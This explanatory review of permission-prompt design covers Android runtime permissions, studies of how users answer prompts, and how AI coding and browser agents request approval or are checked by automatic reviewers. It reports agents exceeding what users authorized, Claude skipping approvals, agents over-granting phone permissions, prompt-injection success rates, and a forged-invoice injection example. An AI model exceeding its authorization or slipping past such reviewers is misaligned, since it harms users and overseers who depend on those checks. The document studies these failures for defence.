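Mayya and Viswanathan (2019), in *Delaying Informed Consent*, tracked 13,599 popular apps from April 2016 to March 2018 to see which ones moved to Android 6.0's permission system, which asks users for dangerous permissions while they use an app instead of when they install it. They classed a dangerous permission as essential if more than 75% of similar apps requested it. Apps that requested many non-essential permissions, relative to the harmless ones they requested, tended to move later. Requesting essential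 permissions was not associated with a later move.

Mayya and Viswanathan found no similar delay in how the same apps had handled Android 5, which kept install-time consent. That makes it more likely that some developers were holding on to blanket access, rather than simply being slow to update their apps. However, the 75% threshold is demanding. The average app requested 2.71 "non-essential" dangerous permissions and only 0.74 essential ones, so many of the "non-essential" permissions must have supported real features.

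The study matched 2,628 apps that moved with the same number of similar apps that had not. Moving reduced the number of non-essential permissions by 6% and left the number of essential ones unchanged. Ratings rose by about 0.1%, or 0.004 of a star for an average app. Apps that moved more than a year after the release of Android 6.0 dropped more non-essential permissions than earlier movers but gained less in ratings.

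In the version published in *Management Science*, Mayya and Viswanathan (2025) report that delaying significantly reduced apps' downloads and lowered their ratings. Apps that displayed advertising and requested excessive permissions were more likely to delay. Developers chose when to move, so other differences between the apps could explain part of these results, but the pattern fits a trade-off between popularity and data. The long transition let the developers who benefited most from the old rules keep using them. An agent platform that introduces a new prompt would have a similar problem if older connectors could avoid the prompt.

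### A procedure for choosing the moment

Android 6.0 replaced one method of asking with another for all dangerous permissions. Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask for Permission*, had proposed choosing a method for each permission separately. They wanted to save users' attention for serious consequences and to avoid interrupting people. Their procedure has five questions, and the designer stops at the first "yes":

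1. Can the user easily undo the action? If so, grant the permission automatically and record which app used it. Changing the wallpaper is an example.
2. Would abuse merely be annoying? If so, grant it automatically. An app that vibrates the phone needlessly is a nuisance, but the user can remove it.
3. Did the user start the action? If so, build consent into a control that the user needs anyway, such as the "send" button for a text message. The system draws the control, so the app cannot fake it.
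4. Can the user change the action before it happens? If so, use a system screen for reviewing it. A user could correct a calendar entry there before an app adds it.
5. Does the action have to work when the user is not there to approve it? If so, ask at installation. A security app that erases messages from a stolen phone needs consent in advance. If not, use a runtime prompt.

Felt and colleagues applied the procedure to 83 phone permissions after surveying 3,115 smartphone users about which abuses would bother them. They assigned 55% of the permissions to automatic grants, 23% to system controls, 16% to runtime prompts and 6% to install-time warnings. They then reviewed the 20 most popular free iPhone apps and estimated that users would see one runtime prompt for every four apps on average.

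They called this evaluation preliminary and had not tested a complete system with users. Wijesekera and colleagues studied the 12 sensitive permissions that this procedure had assigned to runtime prompts on Android. Apps used these permissions far too often to prompt the user each time, so a designer also has to decide how long each answer lasts, which the five questions do not cover.

The table applies the procedure to the plumber's invoice, with a few steps added.

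| Step | Answer that settles it | How to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Label the email "paid" | The user can easily remove the label | No prompt, but keep a record |
| Read the invoice | The user asked for it, and nobody can undo a disclosure of private mail | The mail service lists matching messages and the user picks one |
| Pay the plumber | The user asked for it | A payment screen with the payee, amount and account |
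| Log in to the plumber's website, because the email contains only a link | The agent proposed it, and the user can only accept or refuse | A runtime prompt |
| Pay later invoices as they arrive | The user may be away | Consent in advance, with a spending limit |

The payment screen works only if the bank or the agent's runtime draws it and fills in the details of the actual payment. If the model wrote the text, a forged message in the mailbox could change what the user sees.

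The third question is harder to answer for an agent than for a phone app, because the model has to interpret "pay it" and might treat adding the thief's account as part of the job. A safer rule would treat only what the user's own message mentions as requested. Adding a new payee would then count as initiated by the agent, and the user would have to review it separately.

Picking out each message for an AI agent is tedious, and it leaves the user doing much of the searching. An agent that can read the whole mailbox saves that effort, but it can also read a doctor's letter when it only needs an invoice.

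### When current agents ask

Researchers who design permission systems for agents have mostly tried to ask users less. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 such designs, and 12 of them aimed to reduce the user's work. Of those 12, six have users write their rules in ordinary language, five predict the rules from the request or its context, and one predicts them from the user's past decisions. Only three of the 21 rely on the user to make decisions during the task.

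None of the 21 systems had formally defined rules and enforcement that does not depend on AI while also requiring little work from the user. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it. Lacking that option is a serious problem in a system that reuses answers, because an early answer may not suit a later task.

The commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 relied much more on prompts. Four of the five asked the user to approve actions at least sometimes. ChatGPT's chat mode offered no way to approve actions in advance, and one user complained about the effect in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*. ChatGPT asked for confirmation every time it updated an entry in the planning tool Notion, and the user always said yes. The user suggested a setting that would allow bulk updates for 30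 minutes.

The alternatives to constant prompts gave users little control. Codex's automatic reviewer was off by default and, once switched on, applied to every tool in the session. When Michael and Roesner repeated their test of Claude's "Needs approval" setting, Claude skipped the approval at least three times in June and July.

Both companies now document more options, with fewer prompts by default. OpenAI lists four settings for apps connected to ChatGPT: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and, for eligible apps, allow all actions. "Allow low-risk actions" applies unless another setting overrides it, and sensitive actions may still need approval. Under "allow reading", the assistant could search for the invoice freely but would have to ask before changing anything.

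Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Earlier versions of its coding agent, Claude Code, defaulted to manual approval, while newer versions can default to an automatic mode. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for the company's browser agent. In manual mode, Claude asks before it acts. In automatic mode, it checks each action for safety, blocks those it judges unsafe and sometimes asks the user. If it keeps blocking actions, it goes back to asking about each step. The third mode skips approvals. Automatic mode is the default in the newer version of the browser's side panel.

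The older side panel asks for permission at the start of a task, which phones never did. In manual mode, Claude presents a plan that names the websites it will visit and the approach it will take. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works within it and asks again only before visiting other sites or taking sensitive actions. The plan resembles an install-time permission list, but it is much shorter and the user knows what the access is for. However, the user approves it before Claude has read the pages, so a plan that names the webmail site cannot include a warning about a forged note in the mailbox.

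Some agents also ask for permission on first use. According to Anthropic's connector documentation, when Claude works in a shared chat channel, it asks the first time a task needs one of the user's connectors. If the user chooses "Allow", Claude uses the connector as the task requires and checks again before posting anything that looks sensitive.

The most serious actions have separate rules. In every mode, Claude in Chrome needs explicit permission to change permission settings, authorize other software or enter potentially sensitive information on a website. It is not supposed to make purchases or payments, so it could find the plumber's invoice but would leave the payment to the user. OpenAI says ChatGPT's agent mode asks for confirmation before high-impact actions and has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. But Michael and Roesner saw the agent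 open Gmail without asking, which ChatGPT's chat mode needed permission to do.

Like the advice in *How to Ask for Permission*, these defaults reserve prompts for actions with serious consequences. But Felt and colleagues expected designers to sort the permissions in advance, so that everyone would know which ones required a prompt. In Claude's automatic mode, the model judges many actions as they come up, so users cannot tell beforehand exactly which steps will need approval.

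## Testing whether people judge the request

A well-timed prompt protects users only if they think before answering it. Researchers often start with the deny rate, the share of permission requests that users refuse. A low deny rate can mean that people approve everything by reflex, or that they considered each request and found most of them reasonable. To tell which, researchers have to compare answers to different requests. People who judge requests refuse unjustified ones more often than justified ones, instead of tapping "Allow" every time.

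### What phone users refuse

Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, followed 1,719 Android users in 10 countries and regions for 30 days each. They recruited people through online advertisements and paid them $10. An app that participants installed on their own phones recorded their answers to permission requests and showed them a few questions after about 30% of decisions.

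Participants made 36,152 decisions and refused 16.7% of the requests. They refused microphone access most often (30%) and storage least often (12%). Refusal rates varied by country, from 12% in the United States to 25% in Argentina, excluding Hong Kong, where few people took part.

The overall rate is close to the 16% in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, which followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks. About half the participants accounted for all the refusals that the researchers asked about. The most common reason, given for 41% of refusals, was that the app shouldn't need the permission. People could choose several reasons, and for 13% of refusals they said they just wanted the screen to go away, though they may have been reluctant to admit this. They had misgivings about roughly one in ten of the permissions they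 granted.

Comparing expected and unexpected requests gives better evidence of judgment. Cao and colleagues asked participants whether they had expected a request they had just answered. Participants had refused 12.2% of the expected requests and 26.9% of the unexpected ones. After adjustment for country, type of permission and other factors, the odds of refusal were about 3.4 times as high for an unexpected request.

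Hindsight may account for part of that gap, because someone who has just refused a request may be more likely to call it unexpected. The researchers also asked some participants at installation which permissions they thought the app required. By that measure, the deny rates were much closer, at 10.2% for expected requests and 14.2% for unexpected ones, though people also knew less about the app at that point.

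Some people who denied few requests still cared about privacy. Among the 1,027 participants who made more than ten decisions, 296 expressed strong concern about privacy but denied fewer requests than average. Participants with strong concerns also expected 75% of the requests they saw, compared with 69% for the others. Cao and colleagues suggest that some of these people chose their apps carefully and so had less to deny.

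However, a request can be expected without being justified. Apps never requested most of the permissions that participants predicted at installation, and the researchers suspect that people have grown used to apps asking for more than they need. Someone who has seen many flashlight apps ask for location may expect the next one to ask too, and allow it for that reason. These studies show that people's answers depend on the request, but they don't show that people refuse the requests they should.

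Many people also misunderstand what they are approving. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed 359 people real permission dialogs and asked them to select what an app could do once it had the permission. Each person answered four such questions, and only 22 (6.1%) got them all right. Android's dialog for the phone permission mentioned making and managing calls. The permission also let an app read the phone's unique ID, which can be used for tracking, but 76.5% of the people asked about it did not know this.

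People who understood a permission tended to be more cautious about granting it. In a second survey, of 1,200 people, an invented app for paying utility bills asked for the user's location. Among Android users, 73.7% of those who understood the permission allowed it, compared with 82.7% of those who did not. People who understood the permission were less likely to allow it in five of the six comparisons, though only three of the differences were statistically significant.

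### Why a persuasive reason proves little

Cao and colleagues found that people refused 15.4% of requests without an explanation from the developer and 7.1% of requests with one. The difference remained after adjusting for other factors.

The 7.1% deny rate for explained requests leaves out many refusals, though. An app's own explanation screen can have a button such as "Not now", and a user who taps it never reaches the system's prompt, where the researchers counted refusals. They found 540 such refusals but did not adjust the rates, because only 15% of the apps gave explanations. But the 7.1% figure comes from those apps. About 1,800 explanations came before a decision that the researchers did count, so adding the 540 refusals would raise the deny rate for explained requests to roughly 28%, well above the rate for unexplained ones. This estimate is rough, since some people may have dismissed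 the same dialog more than once, but it means the study cannot show that explanations halve refusals.

An experiment can avoid this problem by showing everyone the same final question. In *Explanation Beats Context*, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) had 473 people try mock-ups of real apps. Each person used four apps, which asked for a permission either at launch or when a feature needed it, and either with or without a reason. Participants then said whether they would grant it. The estimated grant rate was 74% for requests made at launch without a reason and 92% for requests made when a feature needed the permission and with a reason. Giving a reason multiplied the odds of a grant by 2.7, and waiting until a feature needed the permission multiplied them by 1.5.

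Elbitar and colleagues found that participants felt better informed when they had seen a reason, but only 49% of answers were correct when participants were asked to recall what it said. The reasons still raised the grant rate among people who remembered at least one, so inattention does not explain the whole effect. Many participants also mistook the source of the reason, and 37% thought the operating system had supplied it. Shen and colleagues found that 54.7% of iPhone users did not know that developers write the reason shown in Apple's permission dialog. These users may trust the developer's reason as if it came from Apple.

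Wording also makes a difference, as *The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025) found in an experiment with 960 people. One message said that an app needed the camera "to work correctly". Another said that the app could not scan documents without the camera and promised that no personal data would leave the phone. People were more likely to grant access with the second message, and they felt better informed and more in control. A dishonest developer could make the same promise. The paper also examined 720 sentences that real Android apps used to justify permissions, and 30% of them named no function.

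A well-worded reason can persuade users, but it supports the request only if it is true, and users usually cannot check that. Earlier research that Cao and colleagues cite found that a significant share of the purposes stated in Android apps were incorrect.

With an agent, the reason given for a request may come from an attacker. The forged note about the plumber's new bank account includes a sensible explanation for paying a different account. If the agent repeats that explanation in the approval prompt, the user has a reason to approve the theft. A more useful prompt would show facts the bank can check, for example that the user has never paid this account before.

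Shen and colleagues added short factual messages to permission dialogs, such as whether the app would read the data in the background. Participants rated that fact the most helpful of the six kinds tested. Unfavorable messages usually changed more answers than favorable ones. But neither kind helps people judge requests if it only makes them refuse or accept everything. It has to change their answers to unjustified requests more than their answers to justified ones.

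### Choices people make before the prompt

Users may also answer a request quickly because of thinking they did earlier. In *From Discovery to Decisions*, Riyadh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 Android users in the United States about how they found, chose and installed apps and then answered permission requests. Fourteen said they considered whether a permission made sense for the app. One had bought a camera for looking inside the ear and deleted its app when it asked for her contacts.

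Other pressures weakened that check. Eleven participants accepted permissions because they thought the app needed them to work, sometimes despite having doubts. Seven would trade access for coupons or other rewards, and three described allowing requests almost automatically. People were also less careful with recommended apps. One woman said she checked less when an app came from her husband or a friend, because she assumed they had already looked into it. Others had to install an app for a bank, a school or an employer, so they had little choice by the time a prompt appeared.

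A log of taps on "Allow" cannot separate these cases. The same problem arises with agents, whose users have already chosen the product and given it a task. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. A permission system that uses past decisions to predict what users want could therefore end up predicting what they approve out of habit.

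### How people answer Claude Code

Some of the most detailed figures on agent approvals come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The August post promotes an automatic reviewer as a replacement for most approval prompts, so Anthropic had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

Users of Claude Code approved 97% of its permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. This suggests that users read plans more closely than requests to run a single command. However, they may have rejected plans because they wanted the work done differently, rather than to guard against danger.

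Commands are also harder to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. That study analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information.

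Many Claude Code users have turned off some of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule, which lets Claude run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because Claude can write any code and have Python run it. It is unclear from the post whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. If they are percentages of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule lets Claude run nearly anything; otherwise, about a quarter of all users do.

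62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts users still saw.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who were hired through a research vendor and told they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

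Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

This is much stronger evidence than the approval rate, because everyone agrees that the testers should have refused. Still, they had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment and may have assumed that no real damage was possible there. People protecting their own files might do better. The decline over the session is consistent with habituation, but the post does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, so testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

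The post also gives no figure for how often the testers refused ordinary commands. If they refused about 3%, as Claude Code's users do, they were still more than four times as likely to refuse a dangerous one. After 50 prompts, when they refused only 5% of dangerous commands, the difference would have been about two percentage points.

### A game in which people look for threats

In an independent browser game, players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports that the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The data cover 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 rounds.

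The players had chosen a game about spotting dangerous commands, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. In ordinary work, threats are rare and come without warning. The game therefore shows roughly how well people can spot threats when they are looking for them, although the time limit probably lowered their scores.

Even these players missed threats that looked harmless. They approved only 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. But they approved "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project, 64.7% of the time. A log just above the prompt showed that this script would send data to an outside server. Players missed three such disguised commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of a similar kind.

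Suspicion also led to mistakes. Players blocked a harmless command for clearing old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some of the other players who caught every threat had blocked everything, which would make an agent useless.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex. They may be, but the rate alone doesn't show it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them unjustified. The table shows how four hypothetical users might answer.

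| User | Unjustified requests refused (of 10) | Justified requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Careful but a little too strict | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Clicks at random, mostly "Allow" | 0 | 30 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The second and third users have the same approval rate, but one refuses every unjustified request and the other refuses none. The user who makes no mistakes has a higher approval rate than either. When nearly all requests are justified, good judgment and reflexive approval both produce a high approval rate. A lower rate doesn't prove good judgment either, because people can refuse justified requests.

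### Planting requests that people should refuse

A test of whether people judge requests has to mix requests that should be refused with ordinary ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), for example, each participant dealt with an agent that attempted 18 actions, 11 that the task required and 7 that went beyond it. Participants then reviewed the actions that had gone ahead and marked each one as fine, unwanted or uncertain. This helps distinguish users who did not notice an action from those who did not mind it.

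*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared prompt designs using a mix of unsafe and legitimate requests. It divided 80 volunteers among four interfaces, and each volunteer made 12 decisions. Two of the interfaces gave the same facts, but one listed the agent's earlier actions in the order they happened and the other organized them around their combined consequences. Any difference between those two groups would therefore come from the presentation rather than extra information.

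For the assistant that pays the plumber, a test could go like this:

1. Write pairs of requests that look alike. In one, the assistant pays the invoice to the plumber's saved account. In the other, it pays the same amount to the account in the forged note.
2. Give the prompts to a few careful people with plenty of time. If they can't tell which payment is wrong, the prompt lacks the necessary facts, and more attention from users would not help.
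3. Put a few of the unjustified requests among many ordinary ones. If a third of the requests are suspicious, as in the game, people will be on guard.
4. Choose at random whether each person sees an unjustified request early or late. A decline can then be put down to repetition and not to differences between fast and slow workers.
5. Make sure that approval does no harm, for example by changing only the text of the prompt, as Anthropic did.
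6. Record the refusals of both kinds of request and subtract one rate from the other. If people refuse 60% of the forged payments and 5% of the genuine ones, the difference is 55 percentage points. If they refuse 5% of each, it is zero, and the prompt is not helping them choose.
7. Repeat the test with a persuasive reason attached to both payments. If approval of the forged payment rises as much as approval of the genuine one, the reason has only made people more agreeable.

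Such a test needs many participants, because each person can see only one or two planted requests before becoming suspicious. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on Anthropic's 13.6% is about 2 percentage points. A company that ran the same test on 50 employees would have a margin of nearly 10 points, too wide to tell whether a new prompt had raised the share who refuse from 14% to 20%.

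## Letting software decide for the user

Software can spare the user most prompts by predicting how they would answer, applying rules they wrote beforehand, or reviewing each action itself. For the plumber's invoice, a predictor might allow the payment because the user has approved similar ones. A rule might allow any payment under $200 to a saved payee. A reviewer would compare the payment with what the user asked for.

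### Predicting the user's answer

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) built a predictor of Android users' permission decisions, described in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*. They had 131 people use phones with a modified version of Android for an average of 32 days in early 2016. About once a day, the phone picked a request an app had just made for something sensitive, such as location or text messages, and asked whether the person would have allowed it. The answer had no effect on the app. Participants said they would have refused 60% of the 4,224 requests.

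The researchers used these answers to work out how accurate ask-on-first-use would have been. They compared each person's first answer about an app and a kind of access with their later answers about the same combination. The median error rate was 15.4%.

Their predictor used the kind of access, the time of day, whether the app was visible, and the person's past answers, such as how often they had refused this app the same access when it was in the background. The researchers tried adding habits, such as how people locked their phones, but the most accurate version didn't use them. The predictor was a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, here "allow" and "deny". The researchers trained it on four-fifths of the answers and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with a different fifth held out each time.

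The predictor's error rate was 7.8%, about half that of asking on first use. Wrong grants fell from 10.0% to 4.2% of decisions. Wijesekera and colleagues consider wrong grants worse than wrong denials, because a user can grant access later but cannot take back data an app has already seen.

This version needed about 24 answers per person, twice as many as ask-on-first-use. A second version began with other people's answers and asked a new user only about combinations that had not come up before. Its error rate was 3.2% after 12 prompts.

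That figure combines two very different groups of users. For the 53% of participants who allowed or refused almost everything, ask on first use was already right about 93% of the time. For the other 47%, whose answers depended on the situation, it was right only 64% of the time. These users gain the most from a permission system that considers context. After 12 prompts, the predictor had cut their errors by 43%, but it was still wrong about one time in five.

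Even a 3.2% error rate would mean about 160 wrong decisions per person per day at the roughly 5,100 sensitive requests a day that the 2015 study counted, though many would repeat the same mistake. The researchers assumed that no app would try to fool the predictor.

In *Contextual Permission Models for Better Privacy Protection* (Wijesekera, 2018), 38 people tried Android with a later version of the predictor built in. The predictor reduced potential privacy violations by 75%, and participants reported no problems with how their apps worked.

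Software can also recommend settings and leave the decision to the user. In 2016, Liu, Andersen and colleagues, in *Follow My Recommendations*, tested such an assistant with 72 people on their own phones. The assistant asked a few questions about the apps on each person's phone, matched the person to one of a few privacy profiles, and recommended settings to fit. According to Spice (2016), in *It's Automatic*, 49 of the participants used the assistant and 23 did not.

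Participants accepted 78.7% of the recommendations. Some may simply have deferred to the assistant, but participants changed only 5.1% of the settings they had accepted, even after daily messages pointed out surprising behavior, such as an app repeatedly sharing their location. However, each recommendation was a fixed setting for an app, so it could not allow a request in one situation and refuse it in another.

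Users' permission decisions are harder to predict with agents than with phones, because agents keep encountering new kinds of data. A phone has a short list of permissions, while a travel tool might request a birth date, a passport number or a credit card from an agent. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 205 people train an imaginary assistant by deciding what data it could share in scenarios about health, finance, entertainment and other subjects. The researchers then predicted users' decisions by combining a language model, which was given each user's earlier decisions as examples, with collaborative filtering, which drew on the decisions of people with similar preferences.

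The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Without any history from the user, its accuracy was 66.9%, and decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised that by 10.8%. With a stricter confidence threshold, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the system made no prediction in 74.1% of cases. Out of 1,000 decisions, the system would get 149 wrong without the stricter threshold. With it, the system would make 259 decisions, get about 15 wrong, and leave 741 to the user.

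Wu and colleagues found that participants often gave the assistant too much or too little access. A predictor trained on their past decisions would learn these mistakes along with their habits.

### Rules the user writes in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared user-written rules with two alternatives in August 2026. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. One group had to approve each action. In another, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

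The seven actions that went beyond the task included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

| Design | Participants | Overreaching actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

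The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, participants approved 133, and 15 ran automatically.

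People who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts, so those who did may have been more permissive to begin with. But that cannot explain the whole difference, because even when the total includes actions the rules blocked automatically, 60% of overreaching actions still went ahead. The study could not establish why.

A firm rule would have helped with at least one category, access to private information. Every such attempt was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without affecting the task, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known that every attempt would be overreach when they wrote their rules, and a ban on reading bank records would hinder someone who later wanted help with a budget. Narrower rules, based on the recipient or the amount, might be easier to commit to.

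The simulation involved no real money or data. The researcher also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, though the result was similar among the original participants alone.

Rules like these also need software to categorize each action. In a separate test, a model classified tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. A "never" rule based on its labels missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

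Returning decisions to people has another weakness, which appeared in the group with the model. The model sent all seven overreaching actions for a decision to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

### Reviewing each action automatically

Claude Code's automatic reviewer can block an action without asking the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), automatic mode is now the default on every plan.

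Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how the mode reviews Claude's actions. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without review. A separate model reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it makes a final decision. After a block, Claude receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to step in.

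The reviewer receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or tool results, which might contain a prompt injection.

In March, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, though with so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere. The second look explains part of the miss rate on overreaching actions, because the quick decision alone missed only 6.6% of them, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions.

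In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, if a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the reviewer might take that as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user never mentioned.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested this weakness with deliberately ambiguous requests. In one, the user asked an agent to delete old files from certain experiments without saying that it should delete only the user's own. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the intended scope (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones (37%). OpenAI's Codex reviewer approved 93% of out-of-scope actions, and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

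The reviewers missed out-of-scope actions partly because they lacked information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. The researchers added a sentence to each request specifying what the agent could do, such as whose files it could delete and in which part of the system. The reviewers' miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and they blocked only 2% or 3% of authorized actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

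This suggests that written rules are more useful when they address the task at hand than when they set broad categories like those in the August study. Task-specific rules can guide both the agent and its reviewer. However, the researchers took their rules from the benchmark's answer key, and users writing their own may leave out the condition that matters.

It can be hard to check whether an agent has followed even a clear rule. If an agent cancels job 4127, the command does not show whose job it is. An earlier tool result might show this, but Claude Code's reviewer is not given tool results, which protects it from hostile text but also removes facts it needs. In a separate comparison of models that were given the rules, adding tool results reduced misses from 9% to 2%. Ordinary software could look up the job's owner and pass only that fact to the reviewer.

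### Errors in 1,000 actions

The table applies error rates from several tests to a hypothetical agent that attempts 1,000 actions, 5 of them dangerous. One of the tests is Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, in which testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automatic reviewer blocked 89%.

| Who decides, and source of the rates | Dangerous actions allowed (of 5) | Ordinary actions blocked (of 995) |
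|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's reviewer, March tests | 0.9 | 4 |
| Claude Code's reviewer, August experiment | 0.6 | No figure |
| Human testers, August experiment | 4.3 | No figure |
| Claude Code's reviewer, ambiguous requests | 2.7 | 364 |

At the March rates, the reviewer would block about eight actions, and only half of those would be dangerous. It rarely blocks an ordinary action, but there are 199 ordinary actions for every dangerous one. A mistaken block usually does little harm, because Claude can try another way.

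The rows come from different tests, so they do not form a ranking. The March figures combine two samples, one of everyday work and one of known overreach. The August experiment used clearly dangerous commands, while the test in the last row used deliberately unclear tasks. The table still shows how much the result depends on the kind of danger. A reviewer that catches most obviously destructive commands can still miss half the actions that are wrong only because of something the user didn't say.

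Anthropic also compared manual and automatic approval in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatic ones.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. If the safety system flags more harmless sessions in automatic mode, the harmful share will look smaller there. Users also chose the mode themselves, perhaps according to the task. The comparison is consistent with the August experiment, but it cannot show that the reviewer caused the difference.

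Reviewers may matter more for some agents than for others. In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's reviewer on. Against the three Claude models, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with permission checks off, which left the reviewer little to prevent, and none succeeded in automatic mode.

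The text of a command doesn't always show the harm it could do. For example, "make clean" might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file it reads. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. Caper then reviews what changed, which files the command read and whether the command tried to use the network. If Caper blocks the command, it restores the earlier state.

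On tasks with harm hidden inside a program, 7.8% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the program was harmless. The test of Claude Code's automatic mode used another company's model as the reviewer, so it does not measure the product as sold. Caper's approach also depends on rehearsing an action and then undoing it, which is possible for a file deletion but not for a real bank transfer.

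### When the agent answers the dialog

An agent that operates a phone can tap "Allow" itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (August 2026) tested how four models respond to permission dialogs during a task. Some requests were necessary, such as an alarm app asking to send notifications, while others were unnecessary, such as the same app asking for the microphone so the user could stop an alarm by voice. The models granted between 26% and 69% of the unnecessary requests.

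In one experiment, a permission dialog appeared while the agents were working on a calendar task. They granted access in 26 of 32 trials when the dialog named the Calendar app as the requester, but in 0 of 32 when it named PiMusic, a music app, although the permission and the reason given were the same. During a music task, they granted Calendar's request in 9 of 32 trials and PiMusic's in 12, so they did not prefer Calendar in general.

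The task affected the agents' decisions even when the dialog stayed the same. The researchers had Calendar ask for the user's contacts so it could share playlists, an odd reason for a calendar app. Agents granted this request in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task. They seem to have given more weight to whether the app belonged to their task than to whether the task required the access.

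Telling the models to check whether a permission was strictly necessary reduced unnecessary grants to 1.5% or less, but it also reduced necessary grants from 68–100% to 16–53%.

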